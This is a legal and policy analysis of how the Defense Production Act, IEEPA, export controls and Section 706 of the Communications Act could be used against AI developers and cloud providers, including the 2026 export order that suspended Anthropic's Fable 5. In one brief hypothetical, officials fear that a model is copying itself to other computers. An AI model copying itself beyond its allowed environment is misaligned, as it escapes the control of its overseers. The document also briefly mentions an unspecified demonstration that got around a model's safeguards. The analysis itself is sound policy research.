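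The condition would apply to a directive requiring chipmakers to sell all their accelerators to American buyers. It might not apply to a similar directive for cloud capacity if Commerce classified that capacity as a service rather than a material. To limit emergency control of computing, Congress would have to add services and facilities to section 101(b).

The one-year limit also has a gap, because the bill does not bar Commerce from letting an order expire and issuing a similar one the next day. To challenge the second order under the limit, a company would have to persuade a court that the two orders were a single period of control. Had the limit been law when the battery scrap directive took effect on August 27, 2026, that directive would have had to end by late February 2028, but the bill would not have barred Commerce from replacing it with a similar one.

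The bill would transfer some of the president's functions to other officials. It would make the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) the executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee. The OMB director would coordinate priorities and allocations across agencies. The national security adviser would chair the committee without a vote. Most of the other transfers concern the loans and purchases under Title III.

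The bill would require the OMB director or the head of an agency using the act to testify after each annual report, which would give Congress a specific person to question. The president can dismiss either official, so he would lose little control. He already delegates most of the work under current law, but to so many departments that each can leave the explaining to another.

The bill would require every agency with delegated powers under Title I or Title III to write a yearly strategy. The document would list all the agency's actions under those titles, including every priority rating, and explain how they served the strategy. The committee would send these documents to Congress in its annual report. A new website for businesses would have a searchable description of DPA awards, with the name of each recipient and any priority rating.

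For the first time, an outsider might be able to look up whether a cloud company was working on rated contracts. The reports would not include a threat like Hegseth's to Anthropic, because an agency has no action to list if it never issues an order. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study AI and semiconductors, but only how they affect national defense and how industry and agencies can use them.

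Some of the bill's provisions would make the act broader and easier to use. The bill would expand the definition of national defense to include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. It would also let agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies or minerals under Title I. Its definition of critical technologies comes from the law on foreign investment and covers many items under export control, so it probably includes advanced AI chips. The bill does not define "relevant," so an agency could read the word to include the rules that let a supplier refuse a rated order, though that would stretch a provision about procurement.

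The bill would also loosen section 708. It would remove the ten-day minimum for consulting antitrust officials and end the requirements for public notice, open meetings and transcripts while companies draft an agreement. Agencies could keep those safeguards in their own rules but would no longer have to. If the largest AI developers drafted an agreement under these terms, smaller rivals would find it harder to learn what they had discussed.

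H.R. 7688's provision on lawsuits could matter most to a company like Anthropic. It would require a company challenging a DPA order to start in the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Anthropic. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco rested on a detailed record of what officials had said and done. Appeals courts normally decide on the papers an agency gives them and do not question witnesses, so a company would find it harder to prove that an order was really punishment for its criticism.

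In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, under Title III of the Defense Production Act. The act does not mention buying shares. The bill to narrow it would allow such investments only if they left the government with less than 15 percent of a company's equity and the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. The same limits would apply if the department bought a stake in a chipmaker or a frontier AI developer.

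### Whether the emergency condition would restrain a president

A president decides what counts as a national emergency, so he can meet the emergency condition by declaring one himself. To control sales of accelerators, he could declare a national emergency over the chip shortage and make the two section 101(b) findings the same day.

The president might not need to declare a new emergency. The bill requires only that he use the powers "to address" a declared emergency, and several long-running ones involve foreign technology. The Biden administration used an emergency over cyberattacks as the basis for its proposed rules on foreign cloud customers. If that emergency is still in force, government lawyers could argue that keeping scarce chips in the country helps address it.

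But the word "address" would let a company argue in court that the order had nothing to do with the emergency the president cited, besides disputing the two findings. A directive on chips would probably fail if it rested on an emergency over a flood or a foreign election.

A declaration would also draw some publicity and would have to be renewed every year. If Congress ended the emergency with a termination resolution, which the president could veto, the legal basis for the order should end too. Congress cannot currently stop a civilian allocation order this way.

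The condition would therefore do more to stop routine use by departments than to stop a determined president. A commerce secretary could no longer extend the battery scrap model to one industry after another on the president's findings alone. The secretary would need a declared emergency for each industry, or a broad one that plausibly covered them all.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

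The best reason to pass H.R. 7688 is that Congress cannot judge whether agencies are using Title I well when the annual report does not have to list any orders. An accurate list of ratings would help both critics such as Grabow, who thinks the act has come to be used for general economic policy, and those who think officials use it too timidly. A five-year extension would also keep manufacturers from worrying every few months that their orders might lose priority.

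Supporters of a strong DPA could object that the emergency condition would slow the government. Some shortages develop over years without a clear crisis, and the act exists partly to address them early. Requiring a declaration might also encourage presidents to declare more emergencies. This second objection is serious because a president who declared an emergency only to allocate chips could then invoke unrelated emergency statutes by naming them.

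For people who want to restrain the executive, the bill's main weakness is that it barely changes the rules for ordinary rated orders. It changes the general test only by deleting "or appropriate" from "necessary or appropriate," and the president would still decide what is necessary. The dispute with Anthropic was about the terms on which the government can force a company to accept a contract, and H.R. 7688 does not mention those terms. A bill aimed at that problem would state whether a rated order can remove a supplier's usage limits or require the supplier to retrain a model.

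The extension to 2031 would also reduce Congress's leverage. The 2025 and 2026 deadlines forced members to revisit the act repeatedly while the administration was finding new uses for it. A five-year extension would last well past the 2028 presidential election. Until 2031, Congress could narrow the DPA only by enacting a law with the president's signature or overriding a veto with two-thirds of both houses.

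## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and foreign access to compute

While the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government direct American companies as suppliers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets it control their dealings with foreigners. These controls could affect a cloud company with a customer in Shanghai, a developer that sells model access abroad or a startup with a foreign investor. Presidents have used the 1977 law mainly for sanctions, but three orders since 2019 apply it to computing.

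### What IEEPA requires and what it allows

To use IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and then declare a national emergency over it. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president may use IEEPA only against that threat and must declare a new emergency to address a different one.

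The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), lets the president investigate, regulate, compel, void or prohibit almost any dealing in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest." It also lets him block a transaction while officials investigate it. His orders apply to people and property under American jurisdiction, so in practice they govern Americans' dealings with foreigners.

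Suppose a company in another country rents 2,000 accelerators from an American cloud provider. Its contract is property in which a foreigner has an interest, so officials could demand the provider's records, suspend the account during an inquiry, let it continue under conditions or close it permanently. The government normally could not keep the customer's money or data, because IEEPA allows it to freeze foreign property but not to take ownership of it. Since 2001 the act has allowed confiscation, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreigners involved in them.

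IEEPA's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. A company that breaks an IEEPA rule, even by mistake, faces a civil fine of up to about $378,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $50 million cloud contract, the maximum would be $100 million. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Like section 707 of the DPA, IEEPA protects those who comply in good faith, so the foreign customer could not recover damages from the provider for closing its account.

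IEEPA also requires more consultation with Congress, and more reporting to it, than the National Emergencies Act does. The president must "in every possible instance" consult Congress before using the powers, and must consult it regularly for as long as he uses them. He must immediately report on the threat, the powers he will use, his reasons and the countries involved, and then update that report at least every six months. These reports must explain the government's actions, while reports under the National Emergencies Act cover only its spending. But Congress does not have to approve anything, and a president could arguably meet the consultation requirement by telephoning a few members an hour before signing an order.

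### The exemption for information and the TikTok and WeChat cases

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value. It also does not let him restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials." Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988 to stop sanctions from blocking foreign books and films, and extended it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The exemption lists publications, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds among its examples.

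In August 2020 President Donald Trump tested both exemptions with orders against TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would prohibit. The list barred American app stores from distributing the apps, and would later have barred American companies from hosting TikTok's data, speeding up delivery of its videos and carrying its traffic. Most of these prohibitions applied to infrastructure companies, and an order to a cloud provider about a foreign AI service would look much the same.

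Three federal courts blocked the prohibitions within three months:

- **WeChat.** In September, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco ruled for a group of users. She relied on the First Amendment, not on IEEPA. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat, and the government had not shown that a near-total ban was necessary.
- **TikTok's own lawsuit.** Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the ban on downloads in September and the remaining prohibitions in December. The government said it was regulating business deals between companies. Nichols found that the prohibitions would indirectly restrict personal communications and informational materials, because their purpose was to stop Americans from sharing content on the app.
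- **TikTok creators' lawsuit.** Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia reached a similar conclusion about informational materials in October, in a case brought by three people who made a living from their videos.

President Joe Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before an appeals court had decided whether the rulings were correct. The rulings therefore remain preliminary decisions by trial judges, which other courts need not follow. But IEEPA's words "directly or indirectly" strongly supported the TikTok rulings. Congress later seemed to accept that IEEPA was poorly suited to the purpose. In 2024 it passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

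### Whether model weights are informational materials

Courts do not appear to have decided whether the exemption for informational materials covers model weights. A developer would argue that weights are a file of numbers, and that the exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission." The argument is strongest for weights that a developer posts online for anyone to download, because doing so resembles publishing.

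The government would answer that people read, watch or listen to the things on Congress's list, whereas weights are a working part of a machine. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules also support the government, because they do not exempt software subject to export regulations or material that is not fully created when the parties make their deal. The statutory exemption leaves out some exports that the government already controls for national security reasons. Officials could therefore try to defeat a claim that weights are exempt by placing them under export controls first.

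A developer has a reasonable argument that the exemption covers finished weights it has published, and a weaker one for secret weights it sells to a single foreign buyer. Providing access to a model over the internet resembles publishing even less, because the answers do not exist until the customer asks for them. However, the TikTok judges protected a service on which users kept making new videos, so they did not require finished works.

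A customer who rents chips to train a model has the weakest claim, because the customer is buying computation. A foreign company that used the same cloud account to run a news site would have a much stronger one. An order closing the whole account would be open to legal challenge over the news site, even if it was lawful to cut off the chip rental.

### Foreign technology, foreign customers and American money

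**The 2019 technology supply-chain order** covers foreign technology used in the United States. In May 2019, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' efforts to exploit weaknesses in communications and computing systems. His Executive Order 13873 lets the commerce secretary prohibit transactions in technology from companies under an adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction if the secretary finds that the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's rules define the technology broadly enough to include cloud services and AI.

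Commerce first used the power against a particular company in June 2024, when it banned the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The same method could keep a Chinese AI model or cloud service out of the American market, though the model's developer would certainly cite the TikTok rulings.

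The authority was still available in July 2026, but some members of Congress thought Commerce was neglecting it. At a House hearing that month, Republican Bill Huizenga asked why the department had not acted on an October 2025 request from four committee chairmen, according to S&P Global (2026). The chairmen had named high-risk sectors for action, including chipmaking equipment and undersea cables.

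**The 2021 cloud customer order**, Executive Order 13984, required Commerce to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. It also let Commerce restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries. Trump signed the order on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, using an emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Foreign hackers often rent servers in the United States because traffic from an American address attracts less suspicion, and they can abandon the account before investigators arrive.

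The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules, but the department took three years. Its January 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Drawing on Biden's 2023 AI order, the proposal would also have required providers to report within 15 days when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

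Commerce does not appear to have made the rule final by early December 2026, so the rule imposes no duties on cloud companies. Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, which was the main basis for the training reports. The 2021 order seems to remain in force, so Commerce could return to the identity checks without a new order. Those checks would be the most useful part of the rule for any later action, because a provider cannot cut off a foreign laboratory without knowing that the laboratory is a customer.

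In the outbound investment order of August 2023 (Executive Order 14105), President Biden declared a national emergency over countries that use civilian technology to strengthen their militaries, and named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He directed the Treasury to prohibit some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and to require notice of others.

The Treasury's rules, which took effect on January 2, 2025, bar Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if it trains mainly on biological sequence data. Above 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one Biden's AI order set for reports by American developers. The rules also restrict investment in systems intended for military, intelligence or mass surveillance uses, regardless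 of how much computation is used to train them.

The program has since come to rely less on IEEPA. In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act extended the program to more countries and technologies and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new rules. The existing rules continue until the new ones replace them. Congress has in effect turned an emergency measure into ordinary law, so investors have more certainty and the president does not have to renew an emergency to keep the program.

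### Learning Resources v. Trump

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs, after declaring emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over large trade deficits. The drug tariffs began at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. The trade deficit tariffs were at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. At one point the combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

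After small businesses and 12 states sued, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation," which the Court observed were "separated by 16 others." Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it says so expressly and usually sets limits on them. None of IEEPA's nine verbs refers to raising revenue, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the act applies "regulate" to exports as well, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports.

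The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied it. Roberts noted that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's half century. He also cited the government's claims about the stakes, including a $4 trillion reduction in the national deficit. He rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency laws, and he rejected one for foreign affairs in the case of tariffs.

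Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Jackson would also have considered the congressional reports on IEEPA and its predecessor. Barrett joined Roberts's opinion in full, but according to Gorsuch's separate opinion, she considers the major questions doctrine little more than ordinary interpretation. The disagreement over the doctrine therefore affected the result less than a reader of the separate opinions might think.

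Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that IEEPA clearly authorized the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Their most intuitive argument was that because IEEPA lets a president ban imports completely, it should also allow the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that taxing is a different kind of power, however small the tax. Kavanaugh also thought that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, and that the president could impose most of the tariffs under other laws. In a separate dissent, Thomas argued that Congress may give the president most of its powers, including the power to impose tariffs, without limit.

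### What the ruling means for AI companies

The decision leaves IEEPA's ordinary uses intact. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to define the full extent of the president's power over imports. It described the act's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," for example by blocking imports or prohibiting transactions. An American cloud company with foreign customers fits the latter description. The ruling would not prevent the government from requiring such a company to check those customers' identities, keep records or close their accounts.

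The ruling makes it hard for the government to charge for foreign access to compute. Suppose Commerce let foreign companies rent American accelerators only if the provider paid the Treasury $1 per accelerator-hour. That would raise $87.6 million from 10,000 accelerators running all year. Officials could call the payment a license condition, since IEEPA allows the president to act through licenses. A court would probably see it as a way of raising revenue and reject it, even though the same officials could cut off the customers entirely.

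Orders without precedent are also more vulnerable in court now. Roberts treated the absence of earlier IEEPA tariffs as evidence that Congress had never authorized them. A developer could make the same argument against an order that used IEEPA to set safety standards for all American models because foreigners might misuse them. It could also cite the economic stakes, which may be as large for AI as they were in the tariff case.

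The ruling may help companies resist unusual orders under other emergency laws. Government lawyers often say that courts should read emergency statutes broadly because Congress could not predict every crisis. Roberts rejected that argument, but only two other justices joined him on that point, so his rejection of it is not a holding of the Court. Anthropic could cite his opinion if the Pentagon tried to use the DPA to make it retrain Claude. The government would reply that tariffs involve Congress's core power to tax, which a DPA order does not affect.

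### Cutting off a foreign customer and stopping a domestic run

Two hypothetical orders, both of which would stop the use of the same kind of chips, illustrate the scope of IEEPA. The first would require an American cloud provider to close the account of a foreign laboratory that officials believe works for an adversary's military. The second would require an American developer to halt a training run in its own data center because officials fear the model will be dangerous.

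| | Closing the foreign account | Halting the domestic run |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | A foreign military | A model under development in the United States |
| Foreign interest in property | The laboratory's contract, payments and stored data | None |
| Past practice | Decades of sanctions on foreign customers | No known example |
| Company's best argument | The account carries protected information | IEEPA does not cover the run |

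The government would very likely win a legal challenge over the foreign laboratory's account. It could rely on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks or declare a new one. The laboratory could argue that officials had misjudged it, but a foreign company operating abroad has few constitutional rights in American courts. The provider might invoke the act's exemption for information, but that argument would be weak if the laboratory used the account only to train models.

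Halting the domestic training run would be far harder. IEEPA requires both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Officials could cite the risk that foreign spies would steal the finished model as the threat, but spies have no property interest in weights they have not yet stolen. The order would also have trouble winning votes on the present Supreme Court. The justices who applied the major questions doctrine would want clearer statutory language, and those who relied on ordinary interpretation would see that the required foreign interest was missing. Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs would hardly fit a dispute between the government and an American developer.

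Few frontier developers are purely domestic, however. Funds from the Gulf states have invested in several of them. The government could freeze a foreign fund's shares because they are foreign property, but the chips and weights belong to the company, and the Treasury's sanctions normally extend to a whole company only when sanctioned persons own at least half of it. Officials could do more if the developer rented its chips from a foreign-owned company, because the government could stop the training run by prohibiting the rental. The developer could then finish training on American-owned chips, if it could find enough of them.

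### Why chip exports fall under a different law

The controls on selling advanced chips to China rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. After an older export law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept export controls in force for 17 years by declaring an emergency and using IEEPA. ECRA made this unnecessary. It requires no emergency, does not expire and has no exemption like IEEPA's for informational materials.

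ECRA controls the movement of goods, software and technology, usually by requiring a license, so its reach over cloud computing is less certain. Shipping a chip to Shanghai is an export, but nothing physical moves when an engineer in Shanghai rents a chip in Virginia over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. The law firm also notes that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in mid-2026, would give Commerce authority over remote access. Until Congress passes such a law, IEEPA is the safer legal basis for controlling foreign customers' access to cloud computing.

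Commerce can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce used one against an AI model in June 2026.

### The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

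On June 12, just after releasing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says hundreds of millions of people were using the models.

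That figure refers to Fable, the more widely available of the two.

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave Anthropic no details. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

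Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The letter did not rely on IEEPA or any declared emergency.

Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to its three published opinions. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including allies. Commerce's better argument was that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave it good reason for concern about foreign intelligence services. That concern would more easily justify keeping the models from Chinese and Russian users than from a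 Canadian employee in San Francisco.

In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, also questioned whether Commerce had followed ECRA's requirements for interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the July House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Under IEEPA, the president would at least have had to declare an emergency and explain his actions to Congress.

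Commerce eased the order after two weeks. A June 26 letter let approved organizations use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day.

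Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had sued on June 23. Its complaint argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by ECRA and, according to the summary in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), apparently by IEEPA. The order's withdrawal left little for a court to stop, and no ruling on its legality appears to have followed. Such cases are difficult anyway, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

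An order about foreigners shut down a model for Americans because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. IEEPA would not have let the government do this directly to a wholly domestic service. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so the identity checks in the 2021 cloud order might protect companies as well as burden them.

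The episode may also influence developers that never receive a letter. On the day Commerce eased the controls, another AI company said it would first release its new models only to a small group at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June 2026 AI order.

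## Section 706 of the Communications Act and its reach over data centers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president give some communications priority over others, and close communications facilities or place them under government control, even if Americans own them and use them only within the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), by contrast, requires a foreign interest in the property, so it is of little use for stopping a training run in an American developer's own data center. Section 706 also lacks IEEPA's exemption for personal messages and informational materials. But Congress wrote Section 706 for radio, telegraph and telephone systems, and it is uncertain how much of a data center it covers.

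### What each subsection authorizes

U.S. Code's *Title 47* prints the section under the heading "War powers of President." Three of its subsections could affect AI companies.

| | Subsection (a) | Subsection (c) | Subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The United States is engaged in a war | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve American neutrality | The president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States |
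| What it covers | Carriers, such as telephone companies | Radio stations and some other devices that emit radio waves | Facilities and stations for wire communication |
| What the president may do | Give chosen communications priority | Change or suspend federal rules, close stations, or let a government department use or control them | The same, for wire facilities |
| End date | The end of the war | None | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress says so by concurrent resolution |

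In each case the president must also judge that the step is necessary for national security or defense. Subsection (b) makes it a crime to obstruct communications by force during a war and lets the president use the armed forces to prevent it. He could therefore send soldiers to guard a data center's cables, but the subsection gives him no power over the owner.

Subsection (c) has the easiest trigger to meet, so government lawyers might try to apply it to data centers. Its first part covers "stations or devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations," and every computer chip emits some. But for most such devices, the president may only change or suspend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He may close only radio stations, which would include a data center's satellite link, and devices that could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. A rack of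 servers is neither, so he could not use subsection (c) to shut down the data center itself.

None of this requires the president to notify Congress in advance. But eCFR's *Executive Policy*, the federal rules on emergency communications, makes these functions subject to the National Emergencies Act, so a president who relied on a national emergency under subsection (c) would have to name section 706 and send his declaration to Congress. Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, therefore goes slightly too far in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* when he complains that the section grants broad authority "with zero Congressional oversight." The president could still argue that a proclamation of a threat of war under subsection (d) does not come under that act.

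In 2012, President Barack Obama delegated most of these powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director can use them only after the president has issued the necessary proclamations and findings.

### Compensation and penalties

If a government department uses or controls a facility, the owner is entitled to just compensation. The president sets the amount and certifies it to Congress, which has to appropriate the money. An owner who considers the amount too low receives 75 percent of it and may sue for the difference between that payment and just compensation. If the president valued a year's use of a data center at $400 million and the owner thought it was worth $600 million, the owner would receive $300 million and have to sue for the other $300 million.

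Section 706 does not provide compensation for closing a facility. The owner of a closed data center would have to claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, and precedent is unfavorable. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War.

An individual who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison or both. The maximum fine for a company is $5,000. If the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximums rise to $20,000 and 20 years.

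Only subsection (a) protects companies from liability for obeying an order. If a cloud company closed a facility under subsection (d) and its customers sued, it would have no statutory protection like section 707 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). It would have to rely on its contracts or on the general rule that a party need not perform what a government order makes illegal.

### From the 1918 takeover to the internet

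The government's power to close radio stations is older than the 1934 act. Licenses under the Radio Act of 1912 allowed the president to close stations in war, public peril or disaster, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorized President Woodrow Wilson to take possession of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system until peace was made. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) reprints his proclamations. The first took control of every telephone and telegraph system at midnight on July 31 and put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. The companies' managers kept running the systems under the companies' own names, and shareholders could still receive their regular dividends. Wilson added the marine cables on November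 2, nine days before the armistice. The government returned the systems to their owners in 1919.

The 1934 act gave the president permanent power to close or take over radio stations, but his only power over wires was to set priorities in wartime. On December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations and the priority of communications. Eight days later the House committee recommended extending the closure and control powers to wires. It explained that radio and wire circuits often formed parts of the same route, and that the military could not stop to negotiate contracts with several thousand independent telephone companies. The committee added that no agency planned to take over communications in general. Congress enacted the extension as subsection (d) in January 1942.

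President Harry Truman revoked the wartime orders in 1947. Congress last amended the section in 1951, to cover devices that an enemy could use for navigation. Since then, officials have used it mainly for planning. FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* describes it as a basis for the rules under which broadcasters and cellular companies carry emergency alerts. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters but can he* says the section is also among the powers in the Presidential Emergency Action Documents, a secret collection kept for extreme circumstances.

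Roosevelt issued orders under Section 706, though Joyce writes that no president has ever invoked it. But no president appears to have used it to close or take over an internet network or a data center.

### Whether a data center is a wire facility

Subsection (d) applies to "any facility or station for wire communication." The act does not define "facility," and it defines "station" only for radio. Its broad definition of wire communication, reprinted in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934), covers the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. It also covers facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission," including the receipt, forwarding and delivery of messages.

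The routers, switches and fiber connections that carry data in and out of every data center clearly meet this definition, because they exist to transmit signals. The dispute would be over whether the servers and accelerators also meet it.

The government would argue that subsection (d) covers the whole building because the servers take part in receiving and delivering messages. A chatbot receives a customer's question over a cable and delivers its answer the same way. The 1941 committee report supports this argument. It noted that companies "engaged in other businesses" owned thousands of miles of wire, so Congress evidently wanted to cover more than telephone and telegraph companies. The government could also cite a 1941 Justice Department opinion that read the president's wartime power over communications broadly and based it partly on the Constitution. Executive Functions' *Trump's Struggles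 With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech* describes that opinion.

A data center's owner would answer that a facility "for" wire communication is one whose purpose is to carry messages. An AI data center's purpose is computing, and its cables serve that purpose. The chips in a training run exchange signals constantly, but so do the computers in any office. If exchanging signals were enough to bring a facility under the statute, a president who proclaimed a threat of war could close almost any workplace in the country. A court would look for a way to avoid that result, such as applying the major questions doctrine and requiring clearer language from Congress.

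The owner's reading seems right for a building used only for training. The government's reading is more plausible for a data center used to answer the public's questions online, though still doubtful for the accelerators. The difference matters most if officials want to seize or remove equipment, since subsection (d) allows the "removal" of a closed facility's apparatus, which on the government's reading would include the accelerators.

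The government might not need the broad reading to cut off an AI service, because closing only the network equipment would keep users from reaching it. A training run in a single building might continue, because its data and chips are already there. But officials who feared that a model was copying itself to other computers might care more about the network than about the run.

The government would still have to show that subsection (d) applied. A dangerous model is not a threat of war unless another country is involved, and the president can't use subsection (d) for an ordinary national emergency.

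### The Senate report of 2010

The fullest congressional discussion of how section 706 applies to computer networks comes from a debate over cyberattacks. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010) that the president could take over wire communications and "shut a network down." It doubted that he could order milder measures, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or direct companies outside the communications sector, such as power plant operators, to protect their networks.

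The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had a reason to describe the president's existing power as broad, since that made its own bill look like a restraint. The bill would have created new powers for cyber emergencies, and critics said it gave the president a "kill switch" for the internet. The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, replied in a statement the committee published that the president already had that authority, if such a switch was even technically possible. *Myth v Reality* (2011), a fact sheet defending the bill, called section 706 "nearly unchecked authority." But a Homeland Security official had told the committee only that the government believed it might have authority under section 706 and other laws.

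Congress did not pass the bill, which would have barred takeovers, limited emergency measures to 30 days at a time and required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days.

The committee's doubts matter for AI because officials would often want the milder order, such as one requiring a cloud company to cut off one customer or block one model while everything else kept running. Wilson's takeover suggests a way to do this under subsection (d). The president could place a facility under a department's formal control, leave the company's managers in charge and have the department tell them which customer to disconnect. The government would then owe the owner compensation. It would still have to show that the facility was one for wire communication, so an AI developer might fall outside the subsection, like the committee's power plant.

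### Slowing a data center through its carriers

Matthew Conaty, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania and a former FCC enforcement official, is more worried about subsection (a). In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, he argues that a president who considered certain online platforms hostile could use wartime priorities to degrade them or to slow the data centers that power them.

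Suppose a line can carry 100 gigabits per second and a data center needs 40. If the president ordered priority for other traffic that filled 90, the data center would get only 10, a quarter of what it needs. The same order would have no effect on a line with plenty of spare capacity. It would also have little effect on a training run inside one building, because the chips communicate over the company's own network.

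Subsection (a) lets the president choose which communications get priority. It does not mention slowing particular users, so an order that openly slowed one data center would be vulnerable in court. An order that gave priority to nearly every other user would be harder to challenge.

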